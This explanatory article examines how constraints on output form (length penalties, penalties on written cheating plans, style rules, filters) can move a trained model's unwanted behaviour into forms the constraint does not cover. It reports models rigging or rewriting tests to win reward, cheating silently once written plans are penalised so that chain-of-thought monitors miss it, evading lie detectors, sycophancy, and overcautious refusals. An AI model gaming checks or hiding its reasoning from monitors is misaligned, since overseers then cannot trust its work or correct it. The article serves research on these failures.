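# When Constraining a Model's Output Form Hides an Unwanted Optimization Pressure Instead of Removing It

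## What does it mean to hide a pressure instead of removing it?

Developers often find that a trained model does something they did not want, such as padding its answers with filler or cheating on a programming task. A quick fix is to constrain the form of the output, for example by capping its length or penalising any written plan to cheat. Sometimes this removes the behaviour. In other cases the behaviour continues in a form the constraint does not cover, because training still rewards it. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how a model learns its habits, starting with the reward.

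### How a reward shapes a model

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge body of writing. The resulting model can continue a sentence but does not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard steps that follow. Developers train the model on good examples of questions and answers. They then ask people which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments as a single number. The last step is reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the words in the high-scoring answers more likely.

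Optimization pressure is the tendency of training, or of any search, to make whatever earns more reward more frequent, regardless of why it earns more. If long answers score slightly higher than short ones, long answers become more common, whether or not the extra length helps anyone.

Some developers score responses with another AI model instead of human judgments. Others use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program scores a response only on whether its final answer is correct. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to add up all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final answer from the response and give it a score of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise.

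In every version the number is a stand-in. Nobody can write down "helpful and honest" as a formula, so training uses a measurable score in its place, called the proxy reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference between the two as a "proxy gap":

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $r^{\star}$ is what the response is really worth to the developer, and $\tilde{r}$ is the score it gets. With human raters, the score differs from the real worth because the reward model reduces many different judgments to one number and relies on easy cues such as an authoritative tone. An AI judge adds its own blind spots. Checkable answers avoid both problems, but a response that reaches 77 through invented steps still scores 1, the same as one that gets there by sound addition.

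A gap like this may do little harm early in training, when a higher score mostly means a better answer. Harder optimization pushes the model toward unusual outputs that the evaluator's own training barely covered, where a higher score no longer reliably means a better answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

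Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward by means the developer did not intend. People do it too, like the diner in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) who lies about a birthday to get free cake. Formal definitions differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward. This standard is very demanding. If the model may behave in any way, including at random, a proxy can meet it only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives the model nothing to learn from. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead says that reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the model worse, by the true reward, than a baseline model. By that test, a coding assistant that cheats on one task in twenty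 but has otherwise improved a lot is not reward hacking. The first, looser definition is more useful for judging constraints, since a constraint usually targets one particular behaviour rather than an overall decline.

The usual brake on reward hacking is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximizes

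$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde{r}(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version that programmers implement, which works token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The charge for each token is $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probability under the new model and under the old. Suppose the new model gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the old one gave it 0.05. The difference in logs is about 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the token costs 0.23 points of reward.

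*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) lists two purposes for the penalty: to preserve what the starting model knew, and to limit reward hacking. The penalty does not correct the proxy. In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), $\beta$ "prices movement away from the reference distribution", and the penalty is the same for a helpful change as for a harmful one. The trained model is a compromise, the starting model shifted toward whatever scores highly. Keeping a bad habit that the starting model already has incurs no penalty.

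Some models reason in writing before they answer. Lambert gives the example of DeepSeek R1, an early model of this type. Asked for a short poem about a goldfish, it first wrote several paragraphs of notes about bowls, fins and rhyme schemes. Those notes are its chain of thought. Since RLVR scores only the final answer, the notes can take any form that leads to correct answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that reasoning in human language lets overseers look for an intent to misbehave.

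### Constraints on form

A surface constraint is a rule, penalty or filter that applies to the form of an output and not to what the output achieves. It can act during training, by changing the reward, or after training, through standing instructions or by blocking outputs.

A required language is a simple case. A developer might deduct points whenever a model reasons partly in Chinese about a question asked in English.

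A length penalty takes points off for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write it as

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) - \lambda\, \frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\lambda$ sets the size of the deduction. With $\lambda$ at 4, an answer of 200 tokens loses 8 points and an answer of 150 tokens loses 6. If the reward model preferred the longer answer by a single point, the shorter one now wins.

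Style rules often sit in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* includes a rule that Claude's prose should contain no bullets or numbered lists. An O'Reilly article quotes a rule from Claude Sonnet 4's prompt against starting a response by describing the user's question with a positive adjective, such as "good" or "fascinating". The rule is meant to prevent flattery, but most of it concerns the opening words, so a reply that avoids such adjectives complies with that part even if it agrees with a user's mistaken claim.

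OpenAI describes experiments in which one model read the chain of thought of another model that was learning to write code. Whenever the first model found a plan to cheat, such as skipping the tests the code had to pass, the training process lowered the second model's reward. The first model saw only the reasoning and not the actions that followed, so the penalty applied to the written plan and never directly to the cheating.

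The last kind, an output filter, does not change the model. A separate program checks the model's replies and blocks, for instance, any that contain a recipe for a poison. Lambert mentions two such programs, WildGuard and Llama Guard, which can also screen the user's prompt. A good filter responds to meaning as well as to particular words, so it is closer to substance than a length penalty is. But it has only the text, and no information about what the reader will do with it.

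Form can be part of the substance of a request. When a customer asks for a fifty-word summary, they want that length, so checking the word count directly measures part of whether the summary succeeded. Problems arise when form is used as a proxy for something else.

### Four things that can happen

Suppose people in an office answer emails marked "urgent" first. Staff notice this, and soon 60 of the 100 emails they send each week are marked "urgent" when they aren't. The manager then starts deducting a little from the sender's annual bonus for every email that contains the word "urgent".

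The rule might remove the unwanted behaviour, meaning that it becomes rarer in every form and context. People would stop presenting routine requests as emergencies, whether by email or by phone, and real emergencies would still get quick answers. This is most likely if staff had used the word out of habit, perhaps because it was in a template, and had gained little from it.

A cynic would predict relocation. Staff stop using the word but switch to "ASAP" and red exclamation marks, and some interrupt their colleagues in person. Whoever sounds most pressed still gets a quick answer, so staff still have the same reason to sound pressed.

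The rule might also be too strict. Someone who finds water coming through the ceiling of the server room writes a mild note about "a matter for your attention" and gets no reply until the next morning. This is overcorrection, where the fix suppresses the targeted feature so strongly that true quality falls. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, the ordinary term for closing a program, apparently because the word looked violent. He attributes this to the instructions around the models and their makers' choices about training data, as well as to the training method.

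Finally, the rule may have no effect. The deduction may be too small to notice, or the manager may have generalized from one vocal colleague when hardly anyone used the word.

Counting the word "urgent" would distinguish the last outcome from the other three only if people had been using the word. It cannot distinguish those three from each other, because the word disappears in all of them. Real cases are also mixtures of these outcomes. The four outcomes simplify a formal classification by Lamparth and colleagues, which includes fixes that raise true quality while making some other unwanted feature more common.

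Suppose the 60 false "urgent" emails fall to zero, but 45 false "ASAP" emails appear where there had been none. The rule has eliminated 15 false emails and changed the wording of the other 45. A manager who counts only the banned word will report complete success, although the real reduction is a quarter. That may still be worth having, given how little effort the rule takes, but it calls for different next steps than complete success would. Any measured improvement from constraining a model's output raises the same question of how much of the behaviour the constraint removed and how much it only moved into another form.

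### Where the pressure comes from

The answer depends partly on what was driving the behaviour, and it is easy to run together three quite different things.

One source of pressure is training that rewards the behaviour. If the score still favours an effect, and a penalty blocks one way of getting it, continued training will tend to find another. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, is an early description of this idea. In its example, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, so the AI plans to use cocaine. They then penalise every drug on the official list, and the AI plans to invent a new one.

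The argument applies only when the system is searching for whatever meets its criterion, the developers cannot specify exactly what they value, and there are too many options for anyone to list every close alternative to the forbidden act. Arbital contrasts this with noughts and crosses, where a ban on the centre square works because one can check every other square and see that none plays the same role. A commenter on the entry objects that sensible developers would never build a system that maximizes a simple goal minus a few improvised penalties, since such a design looks doomed anyway. That is a fair objection to the happiness machine, but a length penalty in reinforcement learning has roughly this form on a small scale. The KL penalty does, however, keep the search much closer to the starting model than the thought experiment does.

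Users are a second source of pressure. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can reword the request repeatedly until one version gets past the filter. This search happens outside the model, after training has ended, and it can succeed even against a model that would never produce the material unprompted. The most valuable discovery for such a user is a "universal jailbreak", which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* defines as a general way of getting around a model's safety rules. Correcting the reward does not remove the user's motive, but a developer can increase the time and skill an attempt takes.

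The remaining source is a disposition left over from earlier training, which can persist after the reward for it is gone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. The company had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for that personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The habit spread to conversations where the personality was switched off. Some of the models' outputs, including ones with these metaphors, then went into the training data for later models, which strengthened the habit.

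OpenAI addressed the cause by removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data. But a newer model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. For the coding tool built on that model, OpenAI added a standing instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. The instruction constrains the model's output, but the model still has the underlying disposition. OpenAI also published a short command that starts the tool without the instruction, for users who want the goblin mentions.

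## Why does the pressure survive the constraint?

A penalty lowers only the score of the behaviour it targets, so training still favours whatever else scored well. How much of the old behaviour comes back in another form depends on how common each alternative was initially, how highly it scores, and how hard training optimizes. A standard result about the KL penalty combines these factors in one formula.

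### The formula for the trained model

The trade-off between reward and the KL penalty has an exact solution, which Lamparth and colleagues write as

$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tilde{r}(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The trained model's probability for each response is the starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by the total of these products over all responses so that the probabilities add up to 1.

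*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula from the condition that, at the optimum, shifting a small amount of probability from one response to another brings no gain. Per unit of added probability, a response contributes its reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its starting probability, plus a constant that is the same for all responses. Reward minus penalty must therefore be equal for every response, and rearranging that condition gives the formula. Physicists know the result as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

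Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their original relative odds. If the starting model wrote one of them three times as often as the other, the trained model does too, whatever the value of β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) compares this kind of training to a filter that changes the total probability of the accepted answers but not their relative probabilities.

The strength of the optimization depends on the size of β relative to the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a developer can strengthen the optimization without changing β.

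### An illustration with three behaviours

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A model is learning to write code, and its reward is the share of tests that its program passes. Honest work passes half the tests and earns 0.5. The model can also rig the tests, which earns 1.0. It can do this openly, by first writing in its reasoning that it will rig them, or silently, without mentioning it. The starting model does honest work 60% of the time, takes the open shortcut 30% of the time and the silent one 10%. β is 0.25.

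Honest work gets a weight of 0.60 × e², or about 4.43. The open shortcut gets 0.30 × e⁴, about 16.38, and the silent shortcut gets 0.10 × e⁴, about 5.46. Dividing each by the total of 26.27 gives 17%, 62% and 21%.

Now suppose the developer deducts 1.0 whenever the written reasoning contains a plan to cheat. The open shortcut's reward then falls to zero, and its weight drops to 0.30. The other two weights stay the same, but the total is now 10.19, so each makes up a larger share.

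| Behaviour | Starting model | Trained, no constraint | Trained, penalty on open shortcut | Trained, no reward for either shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 60% | 17% | 43% | 92% |
| Open shortcut | 30% | 62% | 3% | 6% |
| Silent shortcut | 10% | 21% | 54% | 2% |

The penalty cuts shortcuts from 83% of attempts to 57%, about a third fewer. The model now takes nearly all the remaining shortcuts without writing down a plan to cheat. A developer who counted only written plans would see a fall from 62% to 3% and might reasonably think the problem was almost solved, even though the model now cheats more often than the 40% it started with.

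In this example, silent shortcuts outnumber honest work by about 1.23 to 1 both before and after the penalty. The open shortcut loses probability, which is split between the other two behaviours in that same ratio, so the penalty doesn't favour silence over honest work. A harsher penalty would barely help, because even an infinite one would leave the silent shortcut at 55%. Changing what the tests reward works far better. If rigged tests earned nothing, with or without a written plan, shortcuts would fall to about 8%.

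### What relocation requires

The formula also gives the point at which a substitute becomes more common than honest work:

$$\frac{r_s - r_h}{\beta} \;>\; \ln\frac{p_h}{p_s}$$

Here $r_s$ and $r_h$ are the rewards for the substitute and for honest work, after any deductions, and $p_s$ and $p_h$ are their starting probabilities. The left side measures how much more reward the substitute earns, and the right side measures how much more likely honest work is at the start. In the example the left side is 2 and the right side is about 1.8, so the silent shortcut wins.

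The pressure therefore relocates on this scale only if there is a substitute behaviour that earns about the same reward as the blocked one, that the constraint does not cover, and that training can find. If any of these conditions is not met, the constraint may work quite well.

The substitute only has to earn more reward than honest work, so its reward need not closely match that of the blocked strategy. In rich settings, such a substitute often exists. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a follow-up to the Arbital entry, gives the example of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for generating strategies for a naval wargame. Eurisko found a nearby strategy several times after the rules changed.

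Whether a constraint covers the substitute behavior can depend on small details. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them edit both the file containing the problem and the file that tested the answer. When one 7-billion-parameter model cheated, it almost always rewrote the test so that every answer passed. A smaller model left the test alone and changed the target number in the problem to one it could reach. Both methods earned full reward. A rule against editing the test file would have covered practically all of the larger model's cheating and none of the smaller one's.

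The same experiments show how much the starting probability matters. Khalifa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train eight off-the-shelf models with a reward they could earn by cheating. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at arithmetic. The researchers then trained the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which contained cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of these models then cheated in more than 96% of final tests. One model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, still hardly cheated, and the researchers can only guess why. So a reward that can be earned by cheating doesn't guarantee relocation, but a few bad examples in earlier training can supply the missing substitute.

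### How stronger optimization can defeat a constraint

Now suppose the silent shortcut starts out very rare, with a probability of 0.001, while honest work starts at 0.699 and the open shortcut at 0.30. The rewards and the penalty are unchanged.

| β | All shortcuts, no penalty | All shortcuts, with penalty | Silent shortcuts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 6% | 1% |
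| 0.1 | 98% | 18% | 17% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 97% | 97% |

At a β of 0.25 the penalty is a real success. It cuts shortcuts from 76% to 6%, and very few of those left are silent. At 0.05 the same penalty on the same model achieves almost nothing. The silent shortcut overtakes honest work where the two sides of the inequality are equal:

$$\beta = \frac{0.5}{\ln 699} \approx 0.076$$

Rarity protects against weak optimization much better than against strong optimization, because the crossover depends on the head start of 699 to 1 only through its logarithm, which is about 6.5. Making the substitute ten times rarer would lower the crossover only to about 0.056.

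A very large β doesn't solve the problem either. At a β of 1, the model stays so close to its starting point that it keeps many of its old open shortcuts, and the penalty helps less than at 0.25. A stronger KL penalty also leaves the model less room to explore (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). In this example, the total number of shortcuts is lowest at a β of about 0.18.

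*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general result, called "Goldilocks' Law". No matter how little a developer can convey about the true reward, there is some proxy that improves on current performance if it is optimized weakly enough. But a sufficiently capable system that maximizes the proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward.

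A small test on ordinary outputs also doesn't reveal where the danger begins. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case in which a hack starts with a probability of 0.02. Scores correlate with answer quality across the starting model's outputs, so the reward looks sound. But the hack has the highest score, so its probability keeps rising as optimization gets stronger.

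The formula still applies without a KL penalty, because the length of training can take the place of β. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the rule for natural policy gradient, an idealised training method with no KL term. After a number of updates, each action's probability is proportional to its starting probability times the exponential of its value multiplied by the sum of the step sizes. More updates therefore act like a smaller β. With a step size of 0.1, the penalised example above would match the β = 0.25 row after 40 updates, when a developer would see the penalty working. It would reach the crossover at about 131 updates and match the β = 0.05 row after 200.

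Published values of β give a rough idea of how strong optimization is in practice. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) set β to 0.001 and compared it with an original default of 0.04. Both values are below the example's crossover, but the comparison is loose because reward scales differ between projects. A real run also stops before it reaches the formula's optimum.

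Experiments broadly support the idea that too much optimization does harm. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested this in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, then declined.

The evidence on whether a larger β prevents this is mixed. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that when a lie detector caught around 70% of deceptive answers, a low β led mostly to undetected deception and a high β to honest models. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested values from 0.001 to 0.1 in training against an AI judge, and evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking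 at every value. The inequality suggests that both results could hold because changing β matters most near the crossover. If a hack earns far more reward than honest work, or is already common, every β in the tested range may fall on the same side of that crossover.

There need not be a crossover at all when the substitute is a matter of degree. Lamparth and colleagues work through a case with two measurable features, which we can think of as length and confidence. The proxy rewards length with weight $a$, and in the starting model's responses the two features have correlation $\rho$. Removing the reward for length then changes average confidence by

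$$-\frac{\rho a}{\beta}$$

If shorter answers tend to sound more confident, $\rho$ is negative and confidence rises, because the reward for length had been keeping it down as a side effect. Halving β doubles the shift, but no value of β brings it to zero. This may explain why substitution can appear even under moderate optimization, as in the experiment where a length penalty made answers shorter but also more confident and less accurate.

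### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that training accounts for every possible response, however rare, but in practice the model learns only from responses it produces. If a silent shortcut has a probability of 0.001, there is a 37% chance that a thousand attempts will contain none. This lack of exploration helps the constraint work, at least for a while. Cundy and Gleave similarly found that a model trained on fixed pairs of answers, which therefore explored less, stayed more honest than one trained on its own attempts.

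Once training finds a substitute, however, it can concentrate probability more than the formula predicts. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), putting nearly all the probability on one rewarded output is easier for a model than reproducing the formula's spread, so with a small β the model tends to collapse onto a few outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this tendency to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not change. A run predicted to produce 54% silent shortcuts and 43% honest work could end up far more lopsided, and chance in the early samples may help determine which behavior dominates.

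Generalization can weaken or strengthen the unwanted behavior. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns on one prompt affects the others. Li and colleagues studied this in a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, their checker accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer. Averaged across the problems, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When the checker accepted each planted answer on only one problem, training cut this average to 2.5%, because training on every other problem discouraged that answer. When it accepted the same planted answer on all 64 problems, the average ended at 16%, with wide variation between runs. With a larger step size, the average rose by 60 percentage points, and all ten runs showed an increase.

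By the same logic, a silent shortcut that works on every task should be reinforced on every task, while a trick that works only in one unusual case should become less common. Which loophole a developer closes also matters. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. The better loopholes to close are those that reward mistakes the model already makes across many prompts.

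Developers want a penalty on openly planned cheating to make a model less inclined to cheat in any form. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could infer the remaining restrictions from enough specific ones, and leaves the question open. Cheating, however, can generalize. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned to cheat on the arithmetic puzzle also cheated on ordinary coding problems.

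A model that cannot write down its plan may carry it out less well, which the first example does not account for. If the silent shortcut in that example earned 0.7 instead of 1.0, the penalty would cut shortcuts to about 30% of attempts, not 57%. By leaving this out, the example makes constraints look worse than they are. Constraints help less, though, if a more capable model can do without the written plan.

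The reward for honest work can change too. In the second example, at a β of 0.05, the model takes the silent shortcut 97% of the time because honest work passes only half the tests. If the model improved enough for its honest work to pass 90% of them, it would take the shortcut about 1% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues saw some signs of this competition between honest work and cheating. Some of their models began cheating when they stopped improving at the real task, although others gave up correct solutions they could already produce.

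## What happens when a reward is corrected for length or style?

Reward models trained on human judgments tend to score long answers above short ones, and researchers have been trying to correct this since at least 2023. Length is a good test case for surface constraints because it is easy to measure and researchers can train the same model with and without the correction.

### Why long answers score well

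People comparing two answers pick the longer one only somewhat more often, but length is much easier for a reward model to learn than, say, whether an argument holds. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on a public set of human judgments in which people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. Their standard reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, matched people's choices 81% of the time when people preferred the longer answer and 57% when they preferred the shorter. For a version built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%, so it did slightly worse than chance when people preferred the shorter answer.

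Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for traits, such as length, that still affect the score after training has reduced many human criteria to one number. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words that the answer shares with the question. Together, such features can outweigh content. Lamparth and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the top-ranked reward model chose correctly 89% of the time when style favoured the better answer and 47% of the time when it favoured the worse one.

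Part of the preference for length is reasonable, since longer answers often contain more information and some users ask for detail. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

### How the corrections work

The first corrections are now mostly of historical interest. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several from 2023 and 2024. Prasann Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the training data by length and also subtracting a length penalty from the reward. ODIN gave the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and discarded the length output before training the language model.

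These methods had drawbacks. Lamparth and colleagues report that on one dataset, balancing the data cut a reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would score 50%. In a later comparison, both data balancing and the two-output design more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

Newer methods try to describe the bias more precisely before removing it. Zhao and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then retrain the reward model so that its scores no longer correlate with those predictions. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) changes the data instead, choosing a limited number of tied comparisons by how much each would reduce the reward's reliance on irrelevant features.

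Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead change the reward model's internal activations. Just before it produces a score, a reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers average the points for wordy answers, average the points for concise answers to the same questions, and take the direction from one average to the other. They then remove each new point's position along that direction:

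$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the point, $\mathbf{p}$ is the direction (with length 1), and $\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ is how far the point lies along that direction. When $\alpha$ is 1, the correction completely removes the component along $\mathbf{p}$ and leaves the rest of $\mathbf{h}$ unchanged. The reward model computes its score from what remains and needs no retraining.

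Lamparth and colleagues offer a definition that covers many of these methods. Choose some measurable features of an answer, such as its length and its stated confidence. Then take a fixed set of prompts and responses, the audit distribution, and find the weighted sum of the features that best matches the reward model's scores. Those weights are the reward's linear reliance on the features:

$$g = \left(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\right)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,\tilde{r}]$$

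This is ordinary linear regression, where $\Phi$ is the column of features, $\tilde{r}$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the audit distribution. The right-hand factor measures how closely each feature tracks the reward. The left-hand factor adjusts for overlap between features, so that an effect of length is not attributed to confidence.

A single-axis mitigation is any change to the reward that brings the weight on one chosen feature closer to zero. The standard example subtracts that feature's whole contribution:

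$$M_i(\tilde{r})(x,y) = \tilde{r}(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature and $g_i$ is its weight. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points for every 100 tokens above the average length and 2 points for every step up a confidence scale. The correction takes off 3 points per 100 extra tokens. The weight on length falls to zero, while the weight on confidence is still exactly 2. A model in training no longer gains from padding, but it still gains from sounding sure.

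The weights also depend on which responses were used to estimate them. Given the curve that Zhao and colleagues found, a developer who estimated the weight from short answers and applied it to long ones would subtract points that the extra length had never added.

### What a correction does to the reward model

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, an older one built on DeBERTa and four recent ones from Skywork and AllenAI. For each school maths problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a concise right answer (171 words on average) and a wordy right answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should pick the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is concise or wordy.

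| Reward model | Right answer is concise | Right answer is wordy | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa shows the classic bias toward long answers. It did well when the right answer was wordy, but its accuracy fell to roughly chance once the researchers removed the length direction, so it had been relying on length.

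The four recent models err in the opposite direction. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models now often score a wrong answer of ordinary length above a correct but wordy one. This overcorrection lowers the accuracy of AllenAI's model by 25 points. Projecting out the length direction recovered most of the loss in three of the four models and barely changed their accuracy on concise answers. The gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant.

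Accuracy also fell, by an average of 22.6 percentage points, when the researchers began the right answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A wrong answer should score higher when it is hedged, but on maths questions Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version above the direct one only 0.7% of the time. After the researchers removed an uncertainty direction, the average penalty for hedging a right answer was close to zero in every model. The corrected models still tended to score direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly, which is what a developer would want.

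The order of a question's answer options also affected the scores. DeBERTa's accuracy on maths questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across positions of the right answer. The correction reduced this to 4 points, but several recent models improved much less.

The corrections did little measurable damage to the reward models' overall accuracy, which is a good argument for making them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, was 70.1% before any correction, 69.3% after the length correction and 70.1% after the uncertainty correction. However, the statistical test only ruled out losses larger than 5 points, and the length correction lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's model by about 2 points.

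Sycophancy was harder to fix. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could judge correctly and added a user who suggested a wrong answer. The five models then favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction also removed useful agreement. On a set of BigBench tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's harmful agreement fell from 37% to 16%, but when the model was wrong and the user was right, its agreement with the user fell from 57% to 17%. With AllenAI's model on maths questions, harmful agreement rose from 76% to 89%.

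Fein and colleagues also class model style as a bias that is hard to fix with a linear method. Reward scores correlated with how typical a text was of a particular language model's writing, at about 0.1 on average and 0.37 in the most extreme case. They argue that this signal is too entangled with content for a single direction to capture. The evidence for this is weaker than for sycophancy, because in a separate test, removing one direction left a simple classifier close to chance at detecting style in four of the five reward models.

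### What happens when the corrected reward chooses the answers

To test how correcting a reward model affects training, Zhao and colleagues used several reward models to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set of labels. With the uncorrected reward model, the trained model averaged 254 tokens per answer and had a length-adjusted win rate of 58.6% against a reference model. With their correction, it averaged 174 tokens, won 62.2% of the time, and followed instructions slightly better. A plain length penalty shortened answers to 227 tokens but lowered the win rate to 57.7%.

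So a careful correction can make answers both shorter and better, at least by these measures. But the win rates come from an AI judge, and the length adjustment is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite a model whose adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when researchers changed only the requested length.

Lamparth and colleagues ran a harder test on the same five reward models. They compared the projection method with a 2025 method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the highest-scoring one. The language model did not change, so all of the optimization pressure came from the selection.

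On AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests, the curve method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across all prompts together from 0.316 to 0.037, as its designers intended. But the selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

This can happen if some prompts tend to get both longer answers and higher scores. Length and score then correlate across the whole collection, even if they barely correlate among the 64 answers to any one prompt. Subtracting the overall curve penalizes length where there was little bias to remove. In the table, a positive correlation means longer answers to the same prompt score higher, and a win rate above 50% means the corrected reward model picked better answers than the original.

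| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, curve | Correlation, projection | Win rate, curve | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
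| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

In all three Skywork models, the curve method turned a mild preference for length into a preference for brevity. On maths problems it had the opposite effect, leaving all five reward models with a preference for longer answers. The accuracy of the answers that AllenAI's model selected on those problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. On AlpacaEval, the projection brought the correlation closer to zero in every model and improved four of the five win rates, but it also produced the worst result in the table, again with AllenAI's model.

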